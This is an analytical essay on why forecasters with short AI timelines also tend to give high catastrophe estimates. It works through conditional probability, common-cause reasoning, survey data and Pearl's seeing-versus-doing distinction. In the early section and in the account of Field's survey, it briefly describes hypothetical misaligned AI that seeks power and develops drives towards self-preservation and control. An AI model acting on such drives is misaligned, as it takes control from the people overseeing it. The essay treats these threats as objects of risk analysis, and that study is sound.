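# Shared causes of short AI timelines and high AI catastrophe estimates

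## AI timelines, catastrophe estimates and three ways they can be linked

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forecast is a probability distribution over dates. For example, someone might put 10% on AGI arriving before 2030, 50% before 2045 and 80% before 2100. A timeline is short if most of the probability is on early dates. A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

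People with short AI timelines also tend to have high catastrophe estimates. One possible explanation is that early arrival is itself dangerous. Another is that both opinions may come from a single belief about intelligence, a habit of reasoning or a circle of friends, in which case the date matters much less than it seems to.

Most of the argument concerns deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. A network of simple connected units processes examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes, so nobody writes out the rules for a task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network's features emerge from this training, not from hand-coding. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are very large networks of this type. Developers first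 train them to predict enormous amounts of text, then refine them, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers did not intend. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that deep learning allows this because developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. He also gives the usual reason to think a wrong objective could matter so much, which is that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong one has an incentive to take power from people.

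### Arrival and conditional risk

Between the timeline and the catastrophe estimate sits conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives. For any end date:

P(catastrophe by the date) = P(AGI arrives by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given that AGI arrives by then)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and the assumption that an AI catastrophe requires AGI. If weaker systems could also cause one, the estimate needs another term for worlds without AGI, and the product alone is only a lower bound.

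Carlsmith worked through a calculation of this form. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people could build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy. (He set this bar somewhat below AGI on purpose.) Five more premises follow, each conditional on the ones before:

- strong incentives to build such systems exist (80%);
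- safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%);
- some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%);
- this grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40%);
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The five probabilities multiply to about 8%, which is in effect his conditional risk. Multiplying that by 65% gives an overall estimate of about 5%. A year later he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

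Carlsmith encourages readers who disagree about the 65% to substitute their own number, but this only works if the other five numbers can stay the same. Someone who thinks such systems are five years away may think so because of a view of intelligence that also bears on how hard they are to control. Much of the dispute about timelines and catastrophe is about whether the 65% can be changed without changing the other numbers.

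The end date also matters. Carlsmith notes that his figures are for 2070, and that they would be higher for a later date or if the systems were assumed to get built. Many p(doom) figures carry no date. A contributor to the online discussion *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalls that the philosopher Toby Ord's influential estimates covered the period up to 2100, whereas other people may mean the few years after AGI, or all of the future. The contributor adds that the difference shrinks if takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) is fast and gives one system a decisive advantage, because nearly all of the danger then comes soon after AGI arrives.

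### Three forecasters

Ruth, a hypothetical forecaster, thinks AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whatever year it arrives. She gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, so she estimates a 10% risk of an AGI catastrophe by then. After reading about faster chips, she raises the 50% to 90%. Her risk estimate rises to 18%, although she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. This is the arithmetic link, and it arises because her estimate has an end date. If she were estimating the risk at any time in the future, and thought AGI was bound to come eventually, her answer would be 20% both before and after reading about the chips. The end date also has a smaller effect, because if AGI arrives in 2095, only a catastrophe in the following five years counts towards the estimate.

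Omar is certain that AGI will arrive well before 2100, so the arithmetic barely affects his estimate. But he puts the conditional risk at 10% if AGI arrives in 2060 and 25% if it arrives in 2030, because thirty fewer years means less safety research and fewer working laws. This change in conditional risk due to earlier arrival itself is the direct effect. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), treats it as obvious, since the world has less time to prepare, react and correct failures. Carlsmith leans the same way when explaining his 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, remarking that fifty years is a long time to make progress. But he also says that his main arguments do not depend on AGI arriving in any particular period. On that view, an early date makes an existing problem worse, and how much worse is a separate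 question.

Ines believes that general intelligence rests on a few simple ideas. She infers that someone will find them soon, so her timeline is short. She also infers that capability will then jump with little warning and people will get few chances to fix mistakes, so her conditional risk is high. She does not base either estimate on the other. Her belief about intelligence is a shared driver, which is a belief, method or social influence that moves both a person's timeline and their conditional risk.

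Suppose a war destroys the chip factories and everyone agrees that AGI won't arrive until 2070. Omar's estimate of conditional risk falls because the world has more time. Ines's stays about the same, because she still thinks intelligence is simple and expects the same jump at a later date. Suppose instead that someone persuades Ines to give up her belief that intelligence is simple. Her timeline and her estimate of conditional risk both change, but Omar has no reason to change his, because he never held that belief.

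Richard Korzekwa, another commenter on Heninger's post, describes a real view roughly like this one, in which AGI is an "attractor state" that current research will fall into by default and with relatively little warning. He says this idea leads to pessimism about timelines, takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment and the chances of coordination.

One formula can represent all three links. If p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, and r(t) is the probability of catastrophe before the end date if it does arrive that year, then the catastrophe estimate is the sum of p(t) × r(t) over every year up to the end date. Ruth's estimate rises because more of p(t) now falls before the end date. Omar's rises because his r(t) is higher for early years. Ines's belief shifts p(t) towards the present and also raises r(t) at every date. Most real forecasters presumably combine the three links,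 so we can infer very little from the fact that short timelines and high estimates go together.

### Common causes, and holding them fixed

People buy more ice cream in hot weather. They also swim more, so more of them drown. Ice-cream sales and drownings therefore rise together, though neither causes the other. In a worked example from Wesleyan University's teaching slides *VN Confounding* (2021), each extra thousand dollars of ice-cream sales is associated with 0.53 more drownings on average.

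Holding the cause fixed means comparing only days with the same temperature. If heat explains the whole pattern, then among 30-degree days, those with high ice-cream sales should have no more deaths than the rest. If they do have more, something besides heat is contributing.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this into a general principle. If two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or they share a common cause. If they share a common cause, then once we know whether it occurred, knowing about one event no longer helps to predict the other. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for his example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance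 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights when the food is bad, both are ill 64% of the time, which is 80% of 80%, as it would be if their illnesses were independent on those nights.

When both actors in the example are ill, the chance that the food was bad is about 88%, so on some nights they fall ill together by coincidence. Similarly, a person may have a short timeline and a high catastrophe estimate without holding whatever belief usually produces both. A common cause can explain a pattern across many people without explaining why any one of them holds both views.

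For AI forecasts, holding the cause fixed means comparing people who agree about the proposed driver, such as people who all think intelligence is simple. If those with shorter timelines still report a higher conditional risk, the remaining link could reflect a direct effect, a second shared cause, or poor measurement of the first cause. Discover's *Statistics When Confounding Variables Are Out of Control* reports a warning from Jake Westfall and Tal Yarkoni that controlling for a poor measure of a cause is different from controlling for the cause. If temperature is measured with a broken thermometer, ice-cream sales might still predict drownings after a statistician controls for the readings. A question about whether intelligence is simple is surely a less accurate measure than most thermometers, so a leftover link is fairly weak evidence that early arrival is dangerous in itself.

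### What counts as a shared driver

Reichenbach required a common cause to make each of its effects more likely. Similarly, a shared driver of AI forecasts must change both the timeline and conditional risk.

Many beliefs meet only one of these conditions. Confidence that computing power will keep getting cheaper shortens timelines but has no obvious bearing on whether AGI would be safe. The belief that human values are fragile, so that an AI with slightly wrong values would be nearly as bad as one with very wrong values, raises estimates of conditional risk without obviously changing when AGI is expected.

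To test whether a belief affects conditional risk, we have to hold the date of AGI fixed. Otherwise every belief about dates would count as a "shared driver", because anything that brings AGI forward will raise Omar's conditional risk by leaving him less time to prepare. We can suppose, for example, that AGI arrives in 2040 either way, and check whether the belief still changes how dangerous we expect it to be. Ines's belief about simplicity passes this test, at least in her own view, but a belief that chips will get cheaper probably does not.

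A belief can also affect both opinions but weaken the link between short timelines and high catastrophe estimates. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a slower takeoff makes timelines shorter, because AI that is useful but not yet general speeds up research along the way. A slow takeoff also gives people more time to notice and fix problems. Someone persuaded by both points would expect AGI earlier but consider catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of Heninger's post, Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's mechanism but thinks another effect outweighs it. He argues that the harder AGI is to build, the later it comes and the more gradual the approach, so early arrival and fast takeoff still mostly go together.

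### Reasons, moods and company

Ines's belief, if true, is a reason to expect AGI soon and to expect trouble, and she and others can argue about whether it is true. Other influences can shape both opinions without being a reason for either. A gloomy temperament might lead a person to expect AGI soon and to expect it to go badly. So might having a group of friends who all expect both.

Heninger, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, suspects that something like this is common. He suggests that people may first form an overall sense of how doomed the situation is, a "general factor of doom", and then base their answers to specific questions on it. He compares this to the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression of a person colours every other judgement of them, and to mood affiliation, in which people respond to the mood around an argument and ignore its content. He proposes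 testing the idea by asking people a range of questions that all bear on doom but have no obvious connection with one another, and seeing whether the answers correlate anyway. He says he has no good evidence that this happens among AI safety researchers, only a vague impression, and he grants that some pairs of answers ought to go together.

The commenter leogao replied that his own answers correlate because a single underlying model of AI generates them, and that Heninger's questions mostly probe that model from different sides. If so, careful thinking would produce answers that line up, and Heninger's test cannot show whether a good theory or a bad mood caused them. Korzekwa's contribution is more useful because it identifies opinions that the attractor-state view does not explain. That view gives no clear reason to think that early accidents will fail to change anyone's behaviour at all,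 that someone will invest heavily in AGI despite a serious effort to stop them, or that narrower AI systems are strategically irrelevant. People who hold the view often seem to believe these things as well. Another belief may be responsible. Korzekwa suggests the belief that institutions and civilizations are as hard to align as AI is, but he finds it only a partial explanation, so mood may still play a part.

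A high catastrophe estimate can also lead a person to a shorter timeline. Someone who already fears AI has a motive to follow every new result, and may conclude that AGI is closer than a calmer reader would think. The fear itself is not evidence about when AGI will arrive, though some of the results may be.

Gloomy people can still be right. If a mood produced both someone's timeline and their catastrophe estimate, the agreement between the two doesn't support either, and each needs its own argument. If a belief produced both, they can be well founded, but they will probably have to be given up together if the belief turns out to be wrong. In practice the two kinds of influence mix, and people find it hard to separate them even in their own thinking. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% with his mood and with whichever considerations are on his mind.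 The people he talks to most about AI risk are also his friends and colleagues, whom he describes as heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to correct his numbers for that, but says he could only do it hazily.

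## What surveys show about how the two beliefs go together

Most of the evidence that short timelines and high catastrophe estimates go together comes from comparing groups. People who work on AI safety expect AGI earlier than other AI researchers do, and they also worry more about it. Few surveys have checked whether the link holds among individuals, and in those that have, it was weak or undetectable.

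### Comparisons between groups

Since 2016, AI Impacts, the group that Heninger writes for, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, which collected answers in December 2024 and released results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. Respondents' combined answers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

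In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees similar questions. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

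The summit group expected advanced AI nine years earlier and had a median catastrophe estimate two and a half times as high. The comparison is rough, because the definitions differ and the surveys took place fourteen months apart. A summit on existential risk also attracts people who already worry about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, while AI researchers averaged 16.2% on a very similar question in 2023.

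Even a perfect comparison of groups would not show whether the two beliefs go together among people in the same group. Suppose everyone at one institute expects AGI around 2033 and their risk estimates average 30%, while everyone at another expects it around 2045 and their estimates average 10%. If we pool the answers, earlier dates correlate with higher estimates. But everyone within an institute gives the same date, so a person's date cannot help predict how their estimate differs from their colleagues'. Some other difference between the institutes, such as whom they hire, could have produced both the earlier dates and the higher estimates.

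### Individual answers at the 2026 summit

The summit organisers also compared each respondent's catastrophe estimate with the year they gave for a 50% chance of AGI. The correlation was −0.25, meaning that people with earlier dates tended to give slightly higher estimates. Dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95% with a standard deviation of 24 points. A respondent whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average would typically have an estimate only six points above average.

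Some of this could be chance. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true correlation among people like these could be moderately strong or absent.

The figure may also be too low. Every respondent's AGI date fell between 2027 and 2045, and the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036, so the survey could not show whether people who expect AGI much later, such as in 2080, worry less. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

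Disagreements of this kind add noise, and noise weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one answer × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means how closely answers agree when the same people answer equivalent questions twice. If both answers had a reliability of 0.7, which is only a guess, a true correlation of −0.36 would show up as −0.25. Even a correlation of −0.36 would leave most of the variation in catastrophe estimates unexplained by dates.

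The arithmetic link that raised Ruth's estimate probably explains little of the correlation, because the question covered the period up to 2100 and everyone gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. The rest is mostly a link between timelines and conditional risk, which could come from the direct effect or from a shared driver.

Another survey question also suggests that shorter timelines go with higher estimates of catastrophe. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents with dates up to 2032 leaned towards more, and those with later dates leaned clearly towards fewer. But answers may depend on how much money the problem already receives as well as how likely respondents think a takeover is.

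### The AI Impacts surveys

A much larger sample would give a better test, and AI Impacts has one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round alone. But the headline results combine everyone's answers to each question separately, so they show what researchers as a whole think about dates and about catastrophe, not whether the researchers who give early dates also give high estimates of catastrophe.

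The totals have moved over time, though not in step:

| Survey round | Year of 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved twelve years closer, but the median catastrophe estimate did not change. In the next round, the date moved only five years closer and the median doubled. If earlier dates directly raised people's catastrophe estimates, we would expect the twelve-year shift to have raised them more than the five-year shift did.

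The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts had already noticed that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Because many people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Three rounds with different samples are also too few to support much of a conclusion about trends.

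Heninger did look at individual answers, from the 2022 round. He picked three pairs of questions:

- the year in which a respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance, and the probability that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after it arrived;
- the probability of human-level AI within twenty years, and the probability of vastly superhuman AI within two years of its arrival;
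- the probability of human-level AI within ten years, and the probability of human extinction because people lose control of it.

The last pair is almost exactly the link between timelines and catastrophe estimates. To Heninger, none of the three pairs looked correlated, and he was unsure what to make of this. The researchers might have a separate, detailed model for each question, or they might not have even a simple model connecting the questions.

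He spot-checked this by eye and gave no coefficients. A correlation as weak as the summit's is easy to miss that way, so the two results are compatible. Individual answers in the survey are also harder to compare because AI Impacts gives different people different versions of its questions. Grace suggested this might explain an odd result in 2022, when the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI of any kind.

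The wording of the timeline question matters even more. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date in the 2024 round was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. The two dates should be close, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. If answers can shift by half a century with the phrasing, they are a poor measure to correlate with anything else.

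There seems to be no published correlation between individual respondents' timelines and their catastrophe estimates for any AI Impacts survey round, including the one released in September 2026. In December 2024, AI Impacts released open-source code along with a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which should make the correlation easier to calculate.

### Field's two clusters

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that covered beliefs related to the two estimates in more depth. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving 111 respondents with machine-learning training or experience. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

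Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found that the ratings fell into two clusters. The "controllable tool" cluster contains the beliefs that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off if it misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the beliefs that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

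Three of the statements bear on timelines and risk. The average ratings by profession were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers are the most confident in current methods, the least likely to say AGI is far off, and by far the least likely to say the risks are overstated. This pattern fits the idea that people's views about current methods help produce their opinions on both timelines and risk.

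The finding rests on very few safety researchers, who were 9.3% of the sample and so numbered ten at most. Their averages appear to come from only seven people, since one average, 1.57, is 11 divided by 7, and the others are also whole numbers of sevenths. Eight, nine or ten people answering on a scale of whole numbers could not produce an average of 1.57. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which was also funding Field's work.

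The other two columns fit the pattern less well. Industry respondents were slightly less likely than academics to call AGI too distant to worry about, yet more likely to call the risks overstated. The differences are small and there were few industry respondents, but these results give no reason to think that everyone who expects AGI soon must also be alarmed.

The statement about distance is also a poor measure of timelines, because it combines a date with an attitude. A person who expects AGI in 2070 and thinks the world needs fifty years to prepare would disagree with it, and a person who expects AGI in 2030 might too. Someone who thinks AGI will be harmless could agree with it because they don't think AGI is worth worrying about, however near or far it is. Field describes the statement as highly correlated with other beliefs, but since it mentions worry, it would correlate with other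 statements about worry even if dates didn't affect how concerned anyone was.

The "timelines" variable in his paper records when respondents want AGI, not when they expect it. The choices ran from never building it to building more powerful systems as fast as possible. People in the "tool" cluster, who think the technology is safe, wanted AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted it never built gave 1.8. A reader who mistook these preferences for forecasts would conclude that people who expect AGI soon are less concerned about it.

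Field's survey is therefore good evidence that opinions about AI risk tend to go together, but only indirect evidence about forecasts. Some of the correlations between these opinions may also be weak. His diagram of the main correlations includes those that are statistically significant and at least 0.25, so some may be no stronger than the link at the summit.

His later interviews suggest that people can agree about a danger but disagree about when it will come. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed on basic questions about timing.

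### Nine questions about doom

Heninger's idea of a general factor of doom came from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change, and who had little faith in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than their colleagues were. This seemed backwards to him, since people who think the current plan is failing should be more interested in alternatives.

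For AI, he listed nine questions: how long AGI will take, how abrupt the takeoff will be, how fragile good values are, how hard it is to teach an AI values, how hard it is to make an AGI corrigible (willing to accept correction), whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment, how hard it is to design good governance of AI research, and how hard it is to enforce that governance.

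Which answers ought to go together depends on a person's theory. Someone who expects AGI to resemble people may think that aligning an AI and aligning a government are about equally hard. Someone who expects it to be very alien may think that teaching it good values is much harder than teaching them to people. Heninger argues that it would be surprising if all nine answers were correlated across many people with different theories. He suggests choosing "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each question and trying to write a plausible future that fits. Only one of the 512 possible combinations is doomy on every question. If many of the others are plausible, people whose answers are all doomy need a reason for ruling those others out.

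Commenters on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, questioned both its example and its conclusion. One, "Ape in the coat", pointed out that worried climate experts usually prefer cutting emissions and may see geoengineering as a competing solution. If so, the experts' policy views are enough to explain their answers, without any general pessimism.

Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speed and catastrophe estimates "really should be heavily correlated", and said he was a bit surprised that they were not more correlated already. If he is right, the weak correlations in the surveys suggest that many respondents have not connected their answers, roughly the opposite of Heninger's worry.

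The attractor-state view that Korzekwa described could explain several of the nine answers, but his list of beliefs it doesn't explain also includes high confidence that computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the present rate. Kokotajlo agreed that these extra beliefs should in theory be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff. He proposed measuring the actual correlation to find out how much bias there is. This is a better test than Heninger's original one, because both sides accept that a strong correlation would be suspicious.

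The commenter leogao's answers to the nine questions are also weak evidence against a single factor. He leaned towards short timelines and fast takeoff, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But he did not expect it to be hard to teach an AGI values, and he thought designing good governance, as opposed to enforcing it, would be relatively easy. Someone answering from mood alone would presumably have been gloomy about those too. However, he is only one person, and he knew about the essay's accusation when he answered.

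### A survey that could separate the links

The surveys do not measure how likely each person thinks a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived on a given date. A survey could ask each person when they expect AGI, and then ask for the probability of catastrophe within thirty years of its arrival if it arrives in 2030, in 2045 and in 2070. Counting from arrival allows the same amount of time for a catastrophe in each case, whereas a fixed end date would allow more time after an early arrival.

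Of the three forecasters from the previous section, Ruth would answer 20% for every date. Omar's answer would fall as the date got later, and the size of the fall would show how large he thinks the direct effect is. Ines would give a high answer for every date. If many people were like Ines, respondents with short timelines would give higher answers than everyone else even when asked about the same year, such as 2045. The direct effect cannot produce that difference, because the year is the same for everyone.

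The question would have to specify why AGI came late. If Ines hears only that AGI arrives in 2070, she may conclude that intelligence is less simple than she thought and lower her estimate of conditional risk. Her answers would then look like Omar's. If the question says that a war destroyed the chip factories, she can still believe that intelligence is simple and change only the date.

Respondents would also need to answer several questions about each proposed driver, such as whether intelligence is simple, so that the analysis did not depend on one poorly worded question. Asking about Korzekwa's extra beliefs would help to detect the influence of mood on answers. Asking about unrelated dangers would also help, because it would address Heninger's question of whether pessimism about one field goes with pessimism about others.

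About 125 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 1,350 would be enough to estimate it to within 0.05. An AI Impacts survey is large enough for this, but it would need a separate, sizeable sample of safety researchers, whose views are most in dispute.

Such a survey would still not prove that a belief causes either estimate, because a person might adopt a theory of intelligence to justify a fear they already had. A randomized experiment would be stronger. Researchers could give some people an argument that bears only on dates, such as news about chip production, and others an argument that intelligence is simple, then see which opinions changed. Field tried something similar by randomly assigning people one of four readings, including a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Opinions barely changed, and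 he detected no significant effect. A short text may be too weak, and even longer discussion has limits, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to look for the cruxes of their disagreement.

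## How far a change in timelines should move a catastrophe estimate

Someone who starts to expect AGI sooner should usually raise their catastrophe estimate. But comparing the estimates of people with short and long timelines is a poor way to decide how much to raise it, because the two groups probably disagree about more than dates. An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be.

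### Two camps and an undecided forecaster

Let W be a claim that bears on both opinions, such as Ines's belief that general intelligence rests on a few simple ideas. If W is true, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If W is false, the chance is 20%. Everyone in the example is certain that AGI will arrive this century, and they count a catastrophe whenever it happens, so no end date can affect their answers. The probability of catastrophe depends on both W and the date:

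| | AGI within ten years | AGI later this century |
|---|---|---|
| W is true | 45% | 35% |
| W is false | 15% | 5% |

Early arrival has a direct effect of adding ten points to the risk, whether W is true or false. If W is true, the risk is 30 points higher whatever the arrival date.

Now suppose one camp is sure that W is true and another is sure that it is false. The first camp puts 80% on early arrival, so its catastrophe estimate is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 35% = 43%. The second puts 20% on early arrival, which gives 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%. The camps differ by 60 points on timelines and 36 points on catastrophe, a slope of 0.6. An outsider who saw only these answers might conclude that each extra point of probability on early arrival should add 0.6 points of risk.

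Nadia, a hypothetical forecaster who belongs to neither camp, gives W a 50% chance. She therefore puts 50% on early arrival, and her catastrophe estimate is 25%. Suppose a perfectly reliable source tells her only that AGI will arrive within ten years. Early arrival is four times as likely if W is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' theorem her credence in W rises to 80%. Her catastrophe estimate rises to 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 39%. If the source had instead told her that AGI would arrive late, her credence in W would have fallen to 20% and her catastrophe estimate to 11%. The two estimates differ by 28 percentage points.

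Suppose instead Nadia learns that AGI will come early because a government is about to build so many chips that AGI will arrive within ten years whether or not W is true. She has learned nothing about W, so her credence in it stays at 50%, and her estimate rises only to 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% = 30%. If she learned that a war was about to destroy the chip factories and guarantee a late arrival, her estimate would fall to 20%. The gap between the two estimates is ten points, or 0.10, which is just the direct effect of timelines with W held fixed.

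### Seeing and doing

Nadia's 39% and her 30% are answers to different questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this the difference between seeing and doing. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) writes P(y|x) for the probability of y when we observe x, and P(y|do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x. A shop's past sales can't show what will happen if it doubles its prices tomorrow, because conditions may have been different when prices were high before. More data of the same kind doesn't help. The shop needs an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

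The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a barometer to illustrate a common cause, since a drop in air pressure both lowers the mercury and brings a storm. In *the causal revolutionary*, an interview with 3:AM, Pearl points out that seeing the barometer go down predicts rain, but forcing it down does not. For Nadia, early arrival is partly like a barometer reading because it is a sign that W is true, but unlike the reading, it also does some damage itself.

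Pearl gives a formula for getting from seeing to doing when a third variable Z affects both X and Y:

P(Y|do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y|X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In Nadia's case, X is early arrival, Y is catastrophe and Z is whether W is true. If AI arrives early, the risk is 45% if W is true and 15% if it is false. The formula weights these risks by her credence in W before learning the date (50%), which gives 30%. For the seeing question, she weights them by her credence in W after learning the date (80%), which gives 39%.

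The formula works only if Z is the one thing that affects both X and Y. Pearl stresses that the observations cannot confirm this, so the answer depends on the assumption. The assumption is doubtful for AI forecasts, because people who agree that intelligence is simple may still disagree about how much power it brings. Sorting people into believers and unbelievers also does not fully control for Z if people within each group differ in how strongly they believe.

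Reichenbach's principle also has an exact form. If P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), and neither event causes the other, then some earlier event C meets four conditions:

- P(A and B | C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C);
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C);
- P(A|C) > P(A | not C);
- P(B|C) > P(B | not C).

Reichenbach called the two equalities "screening off". When air pressure drops, a storm is just as likely whether a working barometer registers the drop or a broken one fails to.

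W does not screen off the date of AGI from catastrophe. Given W, the risk is still 45% if AGI arrives early and 35% if it arrives late. This ten-point difference is the direct effect of the date on the risk. If that effect were zero, the two columns of Nadia's table would be identical and W would screen off completely. The result is consistent with Reichenbach's principle, which covers only cases where neither event causes the other. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* adds that the principle does not require every common cause to screen off its effects.

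The effect of an intervention is also hard to define because people can change the same thing in different ways. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman objected that "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no single value, because losing weight through diet may not affect health in the same way as losing it through exercise. Pearl replied that he had defined the effect in terms of a hypothetical minimal intervention, so it does not depend on the method. A minimal intervention on AGI would move the date and change nothing else, but a real delay would change other things too. An international treaty that postponed AGI by ten years would probably leave behind inspectors and working relationships between governments, whereas a war that postponed it by ten years would leave hostile governments. The two delays could have quite different effects on risk despite being equally long.

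### Why the order holds generally

Nadia's three answers come out in the same order with many other numbers. Let a be the risk if arrival is late and W is false. Early arrival adds d to it, and W adds e. In the table, a is 0.05, d is 0.10 and e is 0.30. Two more quantities describe how closely W and the date go together:

q = P(early | W) − P(early | not W)

s = P(W | early) − P(W | late)

The timelines of the two camps differ by q. Their catastrophe estimates differ by d × q, because one camp thinks early arrival is more likely, plus e, because that camp believes W. Dividing by q gives the slope between the camps:

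d + e/q = 0.10 + 0.30/0.6 = 0.60

An undecided person who learns the date and nothing else changes their estimate by d for the date itself. They also change it by e times the change in their credence in W:

d + e × s = 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.28

If credence in W is held fixed, only d remains, which is 0.10.

If W makes early arrival more likely, q and s are both positive and at most 1. So as long as e is not negative, dividing it by q cannot make it smaller, and multiplying it by s cannot make it larger. The slope between the camps is therefore at least as large as the undecided person's gap, which is at least as large as the direct effect.

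In the example, q and s are both 0.6, but only because Nadia starts at 50% on W and 50% on early arrival. Someone who starts at 90% on W learns less from the date, so their s is about 0.28 and the gap between early and late is about 18 points. For someone certain about W, s is zero and the gap is ten points. People in the camps should therefore change their estimates the least on learning the date, even though comparing the camps gives the steepest slope.

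The slope between the camps also becomes steeper as W matters less to timelines. If q were only 0.1, the camps would barely disagree about dates but would still be more than 30 points apart on catastrophe, giving a slope of 3.1. A steep slope is therefore poor evidence that dates should affect catastrophe estimates.

The assumption that the camps differ only over W is doubtful, because people also disagree about things that affect only dates, such as how fast chips will improve. If most of the disagreement about dates is of this kind, the slope between people falls towards d and can drop below the undecided person's gap. The assumption that the two effects simply add up may also be wrong. Lost time might do more harm if W is true, for instance because a sudden jump in capability leaves no later chance to catch up on safety work. Even then, the undecided person's gap is at least as large as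 the gap with W held fixed, as long as W raises the risk for both early and late arrival.

### The reason for the shorter timeline

News about AI rarely settles when AGI will arrive. More often it shifts the odds a little. Suppose Nadia's probability of early arrival rises from 50% to 60%. Her new catastrophe estimate depends on what moved it:

| What Nadia learns | Her credence in W | Her catastrophe estimate |
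|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% |
| Extra chips raise the chance of early arrival by ten points, whether or not W is true | 50% | 26% |
| A trusted forecaster, whose reasons she doesn't know, thinks early arrival is likelier | 56% | 27.8% |
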